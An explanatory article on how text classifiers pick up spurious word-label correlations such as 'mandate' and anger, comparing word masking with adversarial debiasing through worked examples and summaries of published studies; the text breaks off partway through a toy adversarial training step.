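# Masking bias-prone words in text classifiers, compared with adversarial debiasing

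## How a classifier comes to treat a neutral word as evidence

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to text, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic" for a website comment, or "angry" or "not angry" for a sentence from a forum. It learns its rules from examples that people have labelled, and it can learn rules that nobody intended. If "mandate" appeared mostly in angry examples, the classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of anger and mislabel a plain announcement that contains it. Proposed remedies include masking, which hides the word from the classifier, and adversarial training, which changes the classifier's internal workings so that they carry less information about the topic or group the word belongs to.

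### Encoder and prediction layer

Most neural classifiers use an encoder to turn the text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and a smaller prediction layer to turn the vector into a label. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write this as c(h(x)), where x is the text, h the encoder and c the prediction layer. The prediction layer receives only the vector, so if the vector holds no information about an attribute of the text, the label cannot depend on that attribute.

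*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple classifier. A small pretrained language model, DistilBERT, produces 768 numbers for each text, and the prediction layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Standard training looks for the weights that minimize the average error on the training examples. In the paper's experiments, training changes only the prediction layer, but in many classifiers it also adjusts the language model. Minimizing average error does not distinguish words that express the label from words that merely appeared alongside it in the training examples. The classifier can therefore use any correlation that lowers the average error, which helps until it is applied to text where the correlation no longer holds.

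### The word "mandate"

The worked example here uses proportions from *Neural Contrastive Clustering* (Mowery, 2022), a study of Reddit discussions of COVID-19. In that study, 17.3 per cent of 20,043 annotated sentences expressed anger. Words such as "mandate" and "hydroxychloroquine" convey no emotion, but during the pandemic they often appeared in angry sentences.

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 sentences, of which 170 are angry. Suppose also that "mandate" occurs in 100 of the sentences, and 60 of those are angry. Then 110 of the 900 sentences without "mandate" are angry.

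| | Angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "mandate" | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Does not contain it | 110 | 790 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Among sentences with the word, the odds of anger are 60/40, or 1.5. Among sentences without it, they are 110/790, or about 0.14. The ratio of these odds is about 10.8, and its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, is about 2.4.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, starts from a fixed score, adds a weight for each word present, and converts the sum s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If "mandate" is the only word it can use, the best-fitting starting score is ln(110/790), about −1.97, and the best-fitting weight for "mandate" is exactly the log odds ratio, 2.38. "The timetable begins on Monday" scores −1.97, or a 12 per cent probability of anger. "The mandate begins on Monday" scores −1.97 + 2.38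 = 0.41, or 60 per cent, so the classifier labels it angry at the usual cut-off of 50 per cent.

A common step in preparing data makes this worse. Because angry sentences were scarce, Mowery deleted calm ones at random until the training set was half angry. Doing the same in the example, by keeping 170 of the 830 calm sentences, leaves the odds ratio unchanged but raises the starting score to about −0.39. The classifier now rates the Monday announcement as 88 per cent likely to be angry.

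A real classifier can use many other words, which can reduce the weight it gives to "mandate". If every angry sentence about a mandate also contained an insult that the classifier had learned, it could predict the anger from the insult and would need to give "mandate" little weight. But a good deal of anger is expressed through sarcasm or rare insults that the classifier hasn't learned to recognize, so it still gives the topic word some weight. The log odds ratio therefore measures how strongly a word is associated with a label in the data, which may differ from how much a given model relies on that word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) illustrate this in *UNMASK* with "never", which has an odds ratio of 2.86 for the label "contradiction" in MultiNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. To test whether a classifier relies on such a pattern, they had a language model edit the pattern out of a text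 while keeping the meaning, then measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten patterns that had passed their statistical checks, the language model BERT relied on nine and its relative RoBERTa on six, after training on the same data.

Collecting more data in the same way would not help. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models biased collection as a person who discards examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label, each with probability r. If the two labels are otherwise equally common, the share of the word's occurrences with the favoured label approaches 1/(2 − r) as the dataset grows. For r = 0.5 that is two thirds, and a larger sample makes the skew more statistically significant without reducing it.

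### Which correlations count as spurious

Researchers call a correlation spurious when it holds in the training data but does not come from the label's meaning, as with "mandate" and anger. Mowery calls the resulting error "correlation bias". A bias-prone token is a word, or a piece of a word, that makes the classifier more likely to choose a label without expressing that label's meaning.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of spurious correlation, as *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out. Ravuru and Srivastava use a purely statistical definition, in which an attribute is spuriously correlated with a label if its presence changes the label's probability at all. "Mandate" meets this definition because it raises the share of anger from 17 to 60 per cent, but any swear word would too. Gardner and colleagues accept this consequence and count every correlation between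 a single word and a label as spurious in a task that requires understanding language. They include even the correlation between "amazing" and praise in film reviews, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can be sarcastic or negated. In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein replies that nearly all words correlate with labels, so somebody who knows the subject has to decide which correlations do harm. Eisenstein's position is the practical one for anyone drawing up a list of words to mask, because a list of every correlated word would include most of the vocabulary.

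In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) define two probabilities that help in judging whether a word is evidence for a label. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. For the label "angry", "mandate" is low on both. "This mandate is disgusting" is no calmer with "timetable" in its place, and adding "mandate" to a calm sentence does not make the sentence angry. "Disgusting" is high on both in most contexts. "Not" is often necessary, because removing it reverses the meaning, but it is rarely sufficient. A classifier should therefore use "not" together with the words around it instead of assigning a label whenever it appears.

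### Topic words, group names and artefacts of collection

Topic words name what people are angry about. Mowery (2021), in *Contrastive Clustering*, took the words most closely tied to sentences that ready-made classifiers had labelled angry or negative, and had them sorted by hand. Only 209 of the 1,339 words expressed the emotion. These were obscenities, insults such as "liar", or loaded verbs such as "claimed". Another 318 were typical targets of emotion, such as "quarantine", "virus" and the names of public figures. The anger classifier overestimated anger in every topic. In one small topic it labelled 65.8 per cent of 73 sentences angry, where annotators found 11 per cent. Topic words are probably not the whole cause, since the classifier also overestimated anger in general discussion with no recognisable topic, labelling 46.8 per cent of sentences angry when the true figure was 26.3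 per cent.

The same thing happens outside emotion classification. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to guess a writer's native language from posts in English. The words most strongly tied to Swedish included "sweden", "stockholm" and "malmo", which reflect the topic of a post, not how Swedes write English.

Names of social groups become bias-prone because people use them in abuse. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found "gay" in 3 per cent of the toxic comments in their training data, but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. The data came from Wikipedia discussion pages, and early classifiers trained on them gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. If about 9.6 per cent of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of the comments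 containing "gay" were toxic. The log odds ratio would then be roughly 2.6, close to that of "mandate" in the worked example.

Artefacts of data collection come from how a dataset was put together and have little to do with how people generally use a word. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used set of tweets whose creators had searched for terms likely to turn up abuse. The search brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" became some of the strongest predictors of abuse. A classifier trained on the set flagged 70 per cent of 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most 5 per cent were abusive.

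Annotators can leave artefacts too. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the standard datasets, and they could quickly contradict a premise by negating it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis could correctly label 67 per cent of one of these datasets, SNLI, compared with 34 per cent for always guessing the most common label. Negation words predicted contradiction, and so did "cat", apparently because so many of the original image captions described dogs. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the top cues for contradiction in a model trained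 on hypotheses alone were still negation words: "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

The three kinds overlap. In another of the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues studied, almost 80 per cent of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive texts, partly because of how the dataset's creators had sampled them. Words of some kinds are easier to list in advance than others. Anyone can write down the common names of social groups, but few people in 2019 would have thought of "hydroxychloroquine", and "commentator" looks harmless to anyone who does not know how the tweets were gathered.

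### Two remedies in outline

Masking replaces listed words with one neutral placeholder, such as "it", before the classifier receives the text. "The mandate begins on Monday" becomes "The it begins on Monday". In the worked example, if "it" has zero weight, the score falls back to −1.97 and the probability of anger to 12 per cent. A person or an algorithm must draw up the list, and the masking can cover the training text, the text to be classified, or both.

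Adversarial training changes the encoder and leaves the text as it is. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict an unwanted attribute, such as the topic, from the encoder's vector, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that make this prediction fail. Mowery expects this to work better than masking in theory, because masking ignores a word's context, while a network can also unlearn bias from words that are only indirectly linked to the obvious bias-prone ones.

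### The measures, and what each can hide

Precision is the share of sentences labelled angry that really are angry, and recall is the share of angry sentences that the classifier catches. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Some studies report macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label. F1 can be high even when bias makes a classifier mislabel every calm sentence that contains a particular word. A classifier that catches all 170 angry sentences in the worked example and mislabels only the 40 calm ones that contain "mandate" has a precision of 170/210, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

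A classifier's false positive rate for a group is the share of harmless texts mentioning that group that it flags as toxic. Dixon and colleagues measured this by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a <IDENTITY> person, ask me anything", then comparing each term's rate with the overall rate. A classifier that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero, so the false negative rate is needed as well. The false positive rate also depends on the threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic.

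Measures based on ranking do not depend on a threshold. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But AUC can also miss bias if it is calculated separately for each group. In a simulation by Dixon and colleagues, a model scored both toxic and harmless comments too high if they contained "short". Its AUC was 0.93 within each of three groups but fell to 0.79 when the researchers pooled the groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) therefore also compares harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that do not.

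Mowery measures accuracy on bias-prone sentences, which an annotator marked as expressing no anger but easy for a biased reader to take for angry. Accuracy is the share of these sentences that the classifier labels not angry. A classifier that never outputs "angry" scores 100 per cent, so the figure means little without F1. The set is small, at 263 sentences, and Mowery thinks it understates the problem because it contains only the fairly obvious cases.

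In-domain accuracy is measured on texts from the same source as the training data, where the same spurious correlations hold and relying on them improves accuracy. Out-of-domain accuracy is measured on texts from a source or topic absent from training. Kumar and colleagues' native-language classifier was right 52.5 per cent of the time on posts from the Europe-related forums that supplied its training data, and 25.7 per cent on posts from unrelated forums, where guessing among the ten languages would give 10 per cent. A gap like this does not prove that spurious correlations caused all of the loss, since the new texts may be harder. A fall in in-domain accuracy is also not always a bad sign. Grunenwald and colleagues tested a training method designed to discard unstable correlations. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points in-domain but gained 6.9 to 58.1 points on test data in which they had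 reversed the correlation, which is a harsher test than most changes of source.

Leakage is how well a new network, trained after the classifier is finished, can recover an unwanted attribute from the encoder's vectors. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to judge the sentiment of tweets, using data balanced so that sentiment gave no clue to race. A new network could still predict the author's race with 64.5 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent, although the race labels were themselves inferred largely from dialect. High leakage shows that the information is available to the prediction layer, which may or may not use it, but low leakage may only mean that the new network was too weak to find the information. Leakage also differs from the adversary's accuracy during training, which can be at chance even when a new network can still recover the attribute.

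## The case for masking: take the word away

Masking starts with a list of bias-prone words. A person or a program makes the list by scoring each token on how strongly it is associated with the label, then deciding which of the high-scoring tokens are bias-prone.

### Scoring the words

A common score is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a token t and a label c occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

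PMI(t, c) = log [p(t, c) / (p(t) × p(c))]

In the worked example, "mandate" occurs in 10 per cent of the sentences and 17 per cent of all sentences are angry, so we would expect 1.7 per cent of sentences to be angry and contain the word by chance. The actual figure is 6 per cent, which gives a PMI of ln(6/1.7), or about 1.26. The score is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs only once, in an angry sentence, has a PMI of ln(1/0.17), or about 1.77, and so ranks above "mandate".

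Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, describe a way to score words for bias without training data. They give the classifier a single word as the whole text, and count the word as bias-prone if the predicted probability of hate passes a threshold, usually near 0.5. For a classifier of Wikipedia comments, the ten highest-ranked words included "kitten", "wash" and "snake", which few people would have thought to list. Anyone who can send text to a classifier and read its predictions can compute this score. But one-word texts are unusual, and a word's score on its own may differ from its effect in a sentence.

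A recent variant picks the words during training. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, estimate each token's influence from the network's gradients, flag the most influential quarter of the tokens in each text, and penalize the network for relying on them. When they trained on reviews and tested on tweets, F1 was 0.244 lower on the tweets than on the reviews. When they flagged tokens at random instead, the gap was 0.261. That difference is small given how much results varied between training runs. Despite its name, the simplest version of the method leaves every word in the text and produces no fixed list of words.

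None of these scores distinguishes "mandate" from a swear word, so that requires a separate step. Badjatiya and colleagues suggest exempting any word that appears in a dictionary of abusive terms. Other researchers ask annotators to sort the words, or they compare each word's link to the label with its link to a topic.

### Choosing a placeholder and a stage

The simplest way to mask a word is to delete it. Deletion can leave an ungrammatical sentence, so many researchers substitute a neutral word such as "it", or a special symbol that occurs nowhere else. A placeholder can also keep part of the word's meaning. Badjatiya and colleagues tried the word's part of speech, an entity tag such as PERSON or ORGANIZATION, a broader term from a dictionary, and the average of the vectors for the word and its nearest neighbours. They retrained a classifier with each, then added up how far its AUC for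 each of about 50 identity terms differed from its overall AUC. The total was 2.79 without masking, 1.05 with parts of speech and 0.63 with averaged vectors. With entity tags it was 2.89, slightly worse than without masking, probably because a program that tags names doesn't tag words like "gay" and "blind".

More detailed placeholders do not always help. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, trained a classifier to judge how clearly politicians answer questions. They replaced every personal name either with the same symbol or with numbered symbols that showed which mentions referred to the same person. Macro-averaged F1 was 0.585 with the names left in, 0.570 with one symbol and 0.566 with numbered symbols. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

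Placeholders can also cause errors in large language models not trained to handle them. In an example from *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), a model correctly named the United Kingdom as the European country with the most Nobel laureates in science. After the researchers replaced "Europe" with a location code, the model answered with an invented placeholder, "<COUNTRY NAME>". In that question-answering task, the hidden word was part of the question, but a classifier choosing only between "angry" and "not angry" can often do without the masked word.

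There are three ways to mask words. Test-time masking changes only the text given to a classifier that has already been trained. Retrained masking also changes the training text, so the classifier learns what the placeholder is associated with. Training-only masking hides the words during training but not at test time.

When the list is short, retraining on masked text can give the placeholder the same weight as the word it replaced. If "mandate" is the only listed word and its placeholder is a new symbol, the symbol appears in exactly the same sentences as "mandate" did, so logistic regression would give it the same weight, 2.38. Retraining reduces the weight only if the placeholder also stands for words with weaker links to anger, or is a common word, like "it", that already occurs in many calm sentences.

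### What masking guarantees

Masking at test time guarantees that swapping one listed word for another cannot change the classifier's output. Let m be the function that replaces every listed word in a text with the same placeholder, and let f be the classifier, so that the output for a text x is f(m(x)). Suppose x and x′ match word for word except at positions where both contain a listed word. Masking puts the placeholder at those positions in both texts, so m(x) = m(x′) and therefore f(m(x)) = f(m(x′)). For example, if the list contains "mandate" and "quarantine", then "The mandate begins on Monday" and "The quarantine begins on Monday" must get the same score.

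The proof's only assumption about f is that it always gives the same output for the same input, so the proof covers both test-time and retrained masking, and networks of any size. It also requires a single placeholder. If words are replaced with numbered symbols or parts of speech instead, the guarantee holds only between words that get the same replacement. Whole words must be replaced, because otherwise a word that the classifier splits into three pieces could become three placeholders.

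Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measured the effect of masking on a toxicity classifier. They swapped identity terms in short, non-toxic comments and recorded how much the score changed. Without masking, it changed by 0.140 on average. Replacing 35 identity terms with one symbol, in both training and testing, reduced the average change to zero and hardly affected the classifier's overall AUC. For identity terms outside those 35, masking reduced the average change only from 0.091 to 0.090.

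Equal scores can still be wrong. The unmasked classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. With masking, both scored 0.61. At a cut-off of 0.5, the masked classifier flagged both harmless sentences, while the unmasked one flagged only the first. The classifier had learned to associate the mask symbol with the average toxicity of the comments it appeared in, and gave the symbol alone a score of 0.54. Masking also gives equal scores to texts that deserve different ones. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is often an insult, while "That's so straight" is not.

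Masking words only during training doesn't guarantee that swapping one for another will leave the score unchanged, because the classifier still computes the score from the original text. In logistic regression this might not matter, since a word that never appears in training keeps its initial weight and has no effect if that weight is zero. But a pretrained language model already has a vector for every word. Fine-tuning on masked text trains the later layers to respond to many kinds of vectors, and the vector for "Muslim" may be closer to some of these than the vector for "Christian" is. The two words can then produce different scores even though neither appeared in the fine-tuning text.

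### Train first, then mask

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, recommend training with a word present and masking it afterwards, rather than masking it before training. They argue that if a feature is missing from the training data, correlated features can stand in for it.

A small example shows why. Suppose 100 sentences contain the words "mandate" and "governor" in these combinations:

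| | Sentences | Share angry |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 40 | 0.6 |
| "Mandate" only | 10 | 0.6 |
| "Governor" only | 10 | 0.1 |
| Neither word | 40 | 0.1 |

"Governor" has no link to anger of its own. A linear model trained on both words finds this out, and its best fit is

anger = 0.1 + 0.5 × mandate + 0 × governor.

Now delete "mandate" and train again. Of the 50 sentences with "governor", 25 are angry, a share of 0.5. Of the 50 without it, 10 are angry, a share of 0.2. The best fit becomes

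anger = 0.2 + 0.3 × governor.

"The governor speaks on Monday" now scores 0.5, when it should score 0.1. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The new weight on "governor", 0.3, is the missing weight on "mandate", 0.5, multiplied by 0.6. The 0.6 is the difference between the share of sentences with "governor" that contain "mandate" (80 per cent) and the share of sentences without "governor" that do (20 per cent).

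Training first and masking afterwards avoids the problem. The model learns the weights 0.5 and 0, and then treats "mandate" as absent from every sentence, so the governor's announcement scores 0.1. But the training data must contain some sentences with only one of the two words. If they always occurred together, no training method could determine which of them should have the weight.

Masking after training makes the scores too low on average. In the example, the true share of anger is 0.35, but every masked sentence scores 0.1. The third step of Ghili and colleagues' algorithm therefore adds a constant to every score, using the constant that gives the highest accuracy on a separate set of labelled data.

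They prove that this procedure yields the most accurate classifier that ignores the sensitive feature and never reverses the order in which the best unrestricted classifier ranks two members of the same group. The proof requires the unrestricted classifier to be separable, meaning that it can combine all the other features into a single number without using the sensitive one, and that a higher number always moves the score in the same direction. Logistic regression is separable, but neural text classifiers generally are not, because the effect of one word depends on the words around it.

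The experiments used tables of personal data, not text. On a dataset of 48,842 people, the classifiers predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the sensitive feature. A separable classifier trained without that feature reversed the order of 1.6 per cent of same-sex pairs. With the train-then-mask procedure it reversed none, and accuracy was 82.3 instead of 82.4 per cent. For a neural network, the procedure reduced the share of reversed pairs only from 8.3 to 5.8 per cent. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect test-time masking to work on text, but the proof does not apply to the neural networks most people would use.

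### Mowery's automatic list

Mowery cites this work as a precedent for masking input without retraining the classifier, and in 2021 added a way to build the word list automatically. The method assumes that bias-prone words are mostly the targets of emotion, so they should be tied more closely to a topic than to anger. The data were 10,000 sentences about COVID-19 posted on Reddit between November 2019 and June 2020. Two ready-made classifiers labelled each sentence for anger and negative sentiment, and a topic model sorted the sentences into 20 topics, plus a 21st group for those with no recognisable topic. Annotators labelled 9,169 sentences, but only to test the results.

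For each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens, the algorithm works out what share of the token's sentences belong to each group. It replaces the raw share with the lower end of a confidence interval, the Wilson interval with continuity correction, so that a rare token cannot score highly by luck. For a token that occurs in n sentences, a share p of them in the group, the lower bound is

[2np + z² − 1 − z√(z² − 2 − 1/n + 4p(n(1 − p) + 1))] / [2(n + z²)]

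where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. A token that occurs twice, both times in angry sentences, has a raw share of 1 but a lower bound of only 0.20. For "mandate" in the worked example, with 60 angry sentences out of 100, the bound is 0.50.

The token's emotion score E is the larger of its bounds for anger and negative sentiment, and its topic score T is the largest of its 21 topic bounds. If E is at least as large as T, the token's expressiveness is 0.5 + E/2. Otherwise it is 0.5 − T/2. Suppose 70 of the 100 sentences with "mandate" belong to a topic about government rules. Then T is 0.60, which exceeds E, and the expressiveness is 0.20. Mowery calls a bias-prone token a distractor, and any token with expressiveness below 0.5 counts as one.

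A final step smooths out errors, on the assumption that words with similar meanings should usually get the same label. The algorithm finds each token's nearest neighbours in a set of pretrained word vectors, sorts their expressiveness scores, and gives the token the score at a fixed position in the sorted list. The best setting used nine neighbours and a position near one end of the list, so the algorithm labelled few tokens expressive.

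Scored against the hand-sorted tokens, the algorithm reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.617 with its default threshold, 0.672 with the best threshold and 0.753 with smoothing. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because Mowery chose the settings on the same tokens used to calculate the score. The most damaging words could also be the hardest for the method to catch, because it takes its anger labels from the classifier it is meant to correct. If the classifier labels nearly every sentence containing "mandate" as angry, E may exceed T and the word will stay unmasked.

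To correct the classifiers, Mowery replaced the distractors with "it" in the text they read. Four runs considered between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens for masking, and gave these average results:

| Macro-averaged F1 | Unmasked | Masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, all sentences | 0.672 | 0.652 | −0.020 |
| Anger, bias-prone sentences | 0.292 | 0.447 | +0.155 |
| Negative sentiment, all sentences | 0.702 | 0.669 | −0.033 |
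| Negative sentiment, bias-prone sentences | 0.361 | 0.464 | +0.103 |

The gain on the 199 bias-prone sentences is larger than it looks. None of those sentences expresses anger, so if the classifier labels even one of them "angry", F1 for that label is zero and the average of the two labels cannot exceed 0.5. By the F1 formula, an average of 0.292 means that the classifier got about 41 per cent of these sentences right, and 0.447 means about 81 per cent.

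The masked classifier then made the opposite mistake and found too little anger. These are five of the 21 groups, with the percentage of sentences that were angry:

| Group | Annotators | Unmasked classifier | Masked classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognisable topic (6,729 sentences) | 26.3 | 46.8 | 17.2 |
| Topic with 233 sentences | 36.1 | 58.4 | 15.5 |
| Topic with 123 sentences | 6.5 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
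| Topic with 73 sentences | 11.0 | 65.8 | 20.5 |
| Topic with 41 sentences | 51.2 | 97.6 | 80.5 |

Masking brought the estimate closer to the annotators' figure in every group except the one with 123 sentences. But 18 of the 21 estimates were too low after masking, whereas all 21 had been too high before. In the topic with 233 sentences, masking turned an overestimate of 22 percentage points into an underestimate of 21.

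One likely reason is that the unmasked classifier missed some real anger, and its false alarms partly made up for that in the totals. Masking removes false alarms but does not find the missed anger. It probably also removes too much. The annotators counted "the", "next" and "today" as distractors, so an algorithm that matched their choices perfectly would replace much of a sentence with "it", and the classifier would lose the context it needs to recognise sarcasm or a complaint. A third likely reason is that Mowery did not adjust the scores afterwards, as the train-then-mask procedure does. A small labelled sample would be enough to choose a new threshold, which would help anyone who wants to know how common anger is. A new threshold would not restore the lost context, though, and in 2022 Mowery turned to adversarial training to avoid masking altogether.

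### Masking across four platforms

In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) tested masking on hate speech, with training and test data from different websites. They used about 10,000 to 75,000 posts from each of Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They chose datasets whose creators had avoided searching for particular keywords, to limit the kind of artefact that made "commentator" a sign of abuse.

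They scored every token by its PMI with the hateful label, gave extra weight to the most informative tokens, and averaged the rescaled scores across the four platforms. Averaging lowered the rank of "RT", which marks a retweet, because it predicted hate mainly on Twitter. Two annotators then sorted the top 200 tokens. They labeled a token authentic if it could itself convey hate or often appeared in hateful contexts, like a slur or "kill", and spurious if it should not predict hate. They also noted whether each token referred to a minority group. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. They had the most trouble with word fragments and with terms they interpreted differently.

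The resulting list had 40 spurious identity tokens, such as "jews", "muslim" and "women", and about twice as many other spurious tokens, such as "people", "country" and "streets". Ramponi and Tonelli either deleted the tokens from the training text or replaced them with a special symbol, then fine-tuned BERT. They left the test text unchanged, so this was training-only masking. They trained on each of the four platforms and tested on all four, running each combination three times. They calculated false positive rates only on test posts that contain one of the identity tokens.

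| Treatment of the training text | Twitter to Stormfront: false positives (%) | Twitter to Stormfront: F1 | Average across platforms: false positives (%) | Average across platforms: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 67.7 | 23.6 | 64.0 |
| Identity tokens deleted | 21.7 | 67.0 | 17.2 | 62.6 |
| Identity tokens masked | 11.6 | 63.1 | 11.8 | 62.0 |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 36.9 | 67.1 | 23.2 | 63.9 |

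(F1 is macro-averaged and multiplied by 100. The averages cover the 12 combinations in which the training and test platforms differed.)

Masking identity tokens produced fewer false positives than deleting them in all 16 combinations of training and test platforms, including the four where the two platforms were the same. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that deletion makes the classifier rely more on the surrounding words, while masking makes it associate the label with the mask symbol, which never appears in the test text.

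This is another form of the argument for training first and masking afterwards. In the example with "governor", replacing "mandate" with a symbol in the training text would give the symbol the weight of 0.5 and leave "governor" at zero. The symbol doesn't appear in the test text, so its weight has no effect there. Deleting "mandate" from the training text would instead give "governor" a weight of 0.3. The explanation also fits the results of Garg and colleagues, who kept their symbol in the test text, where the classifier still associated it with toxicity.

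The improvement came with a drop in F1 in 14 of the 16 combinations, usually of one to three points. The drop was 4.6 points from Twitter to Stormfront, where the three masked runs also varied a good deal. The study doesn't report a false negative rate for posts that mention the groups, so it is unclear how much of the drop in false alarms came from the classifier flagging fewer posts overall, including real hate.

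Masking the other spurious tokens made almost no difference, which is disappointing if hiding topic words was meant to help a classifier cope with a new platform. This may be because the list was made by averaging across platforms, which favours tokens that predict hate everywhere. The tokens most likely to mislead a classifier on a new platform are those that predict hate only on the old one. Many of the listed tokens were also fragments such as "s" and "ing", which occur in all kinds of words.

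Ramponi and Tonelli compared masking with deletion and with training only on the third of the examples that were most ambiguous for BERT. Training on that third raised false positives to 26.0 per cent across platforms and lowered F1 to 62.9. Their results support masking over deletion, but they did not test adversarial training, so they don't show whether changing the encoder would have done better.

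### Access, cost and auditing

Test-time masking works even when the user cannot access the classifier's weights. Adversarial training has to change the encoder's weights, which is impossible when a company offers a model only as an online service. Mowery treated both classifiers as black boxes with unknown training data, and the one-word test of Badjatiya and colleagues can produce a list of words to mask under the same conditions. Finance researchers use placeholders such as "FIRM_1" to stop language models from using what they remember about a company. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the popularity of these placeholders to ease of use and the freedom to keep using state-of-the-art models, but they found that the placeholders also remove useful information.

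Masking takes little computation or manual work. Once a list exists, test-time masking needs one dictionary lookup per word. Training-only masking requires a new round of training, but for Ramponi and Tonelli that took between 10 and 40 minutes on a single graphics processor, and two people sorted 200 tokens by hand. Adversarial training usually needs labels for the topic of each text or for the group its author belongs to, but neither form of masking does.

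People can also read and dispute a list of masked words. Ramponi and Tonelli's 40 identity tokens include "guy", "america" and the fragment "grate", and a reader who objects to one can remove it and measure what happens. With test-time masking, the change takes effect at once. Adversarial training spreads its changes over millions of an encoder's weights and leaves nothing comparable to inspect. Ramponi and Tonelli propose that anyone who publishes a dataset should also publish its most predictive tokens for each label, the label's definition and the scoring method, so that later users can see which words a classifier is likely to misuse before they train one.

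## The case for adversarial training: change what the network encodes

People who prefer adversarial training to masking, despite the access it needs and its lack of a readable list, think much of the bias lies outside single words. "No jab, no job from Monday" is about a vaccine mandate, but a list of topic words could easily miss every word in it. Masking also treats every "mandate" alike, including the one in "The voters gave her a clear mandate". Mowery's objection that masking ignores context and indirectly linked words applies to sentences like these.

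Elazar and Goldberg apply the argument to facts about the writer. If a lender scores applicants partly on their writing, the wording can reveal an applicant's age, gender or race even when they never mention it.

Supporters of adversarial training therefore leave the text alone and try to remove the information from the vector, whatever word, phrase or spelling it came from. Unlike masking, adversarial training does not guarantee that swapping one topic word for another will leave the classifier's output unchanged, because it only reduces the information on average over the training texts.

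### The objective

The prediction layer predicts the label y from the encoder's vector h(x), and the adversary predicts the unwanted attribute z from the same vector. Each prediction has a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Call the average loss on the label L_y and the average loss on the attribute L_z. Then:

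- the prediction layer minimizes L_y
- the adversary minimizes L_z
- the encoder minimizes L_y − λL_z

The minus sign makes the encoder's loss fall when the adversary makes errors, and λ sets how much those errors count. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) devised this scheme in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* for image classifiers that are trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, and then used on another. The unwanted attribute in that case was the source of the picture.

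A short derivation shows why the scheme should remove information. Suppose the adversary is as good as any network could be. Its loss is then the conditional entropy H(z | h(x)), the uncertainty about the attribute that remains for someone who has the vector. If half of all texts have the attribute, this is 0 when the vector settles the matter, and ln 2, or about 0.69, when the vector holds no information about it. The information in the vector is the uncertainty without it minus the uncertainty with it:

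I(z; h(x)) = H(z) − H(z | h(x))

Substituting this into the encoder's objective gives

L_y − λH(z | h(x)) = L_y + λI(z; h(x)) − λH(z)

The last term does not depend on the encoder, so against a perfect adversary the encoder minimizes the label loss plus λ times the information the vector contains about the attribute. A real adversary has a higher loss than a perfect one, which makes the vector seem to contain less information about the attribute than it does.

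### One training step

The gradient of a loss is the rate at which the loss rises as a weight rises, and ordinary training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Let g_y and g_z be the gradients of L_y and L_z for one of the encoder's weights, w, and let μ be the step size. The update is

w ← w − μ(g_y − λg_z)

In a toy example, the encoder outputs a single number, v = w × x, where x is 1 for a sentence about government rules and −1 for any other. The prediction layer gives the probability of anger as σ(v), and the adversary gives the probability that the sentence is about government rules as σ(2v). The function σ is the one logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. Training starts with w = 1 and μ = 0.1 and uses the sentence "This mandate is disgusting", which is angry and about government rules.

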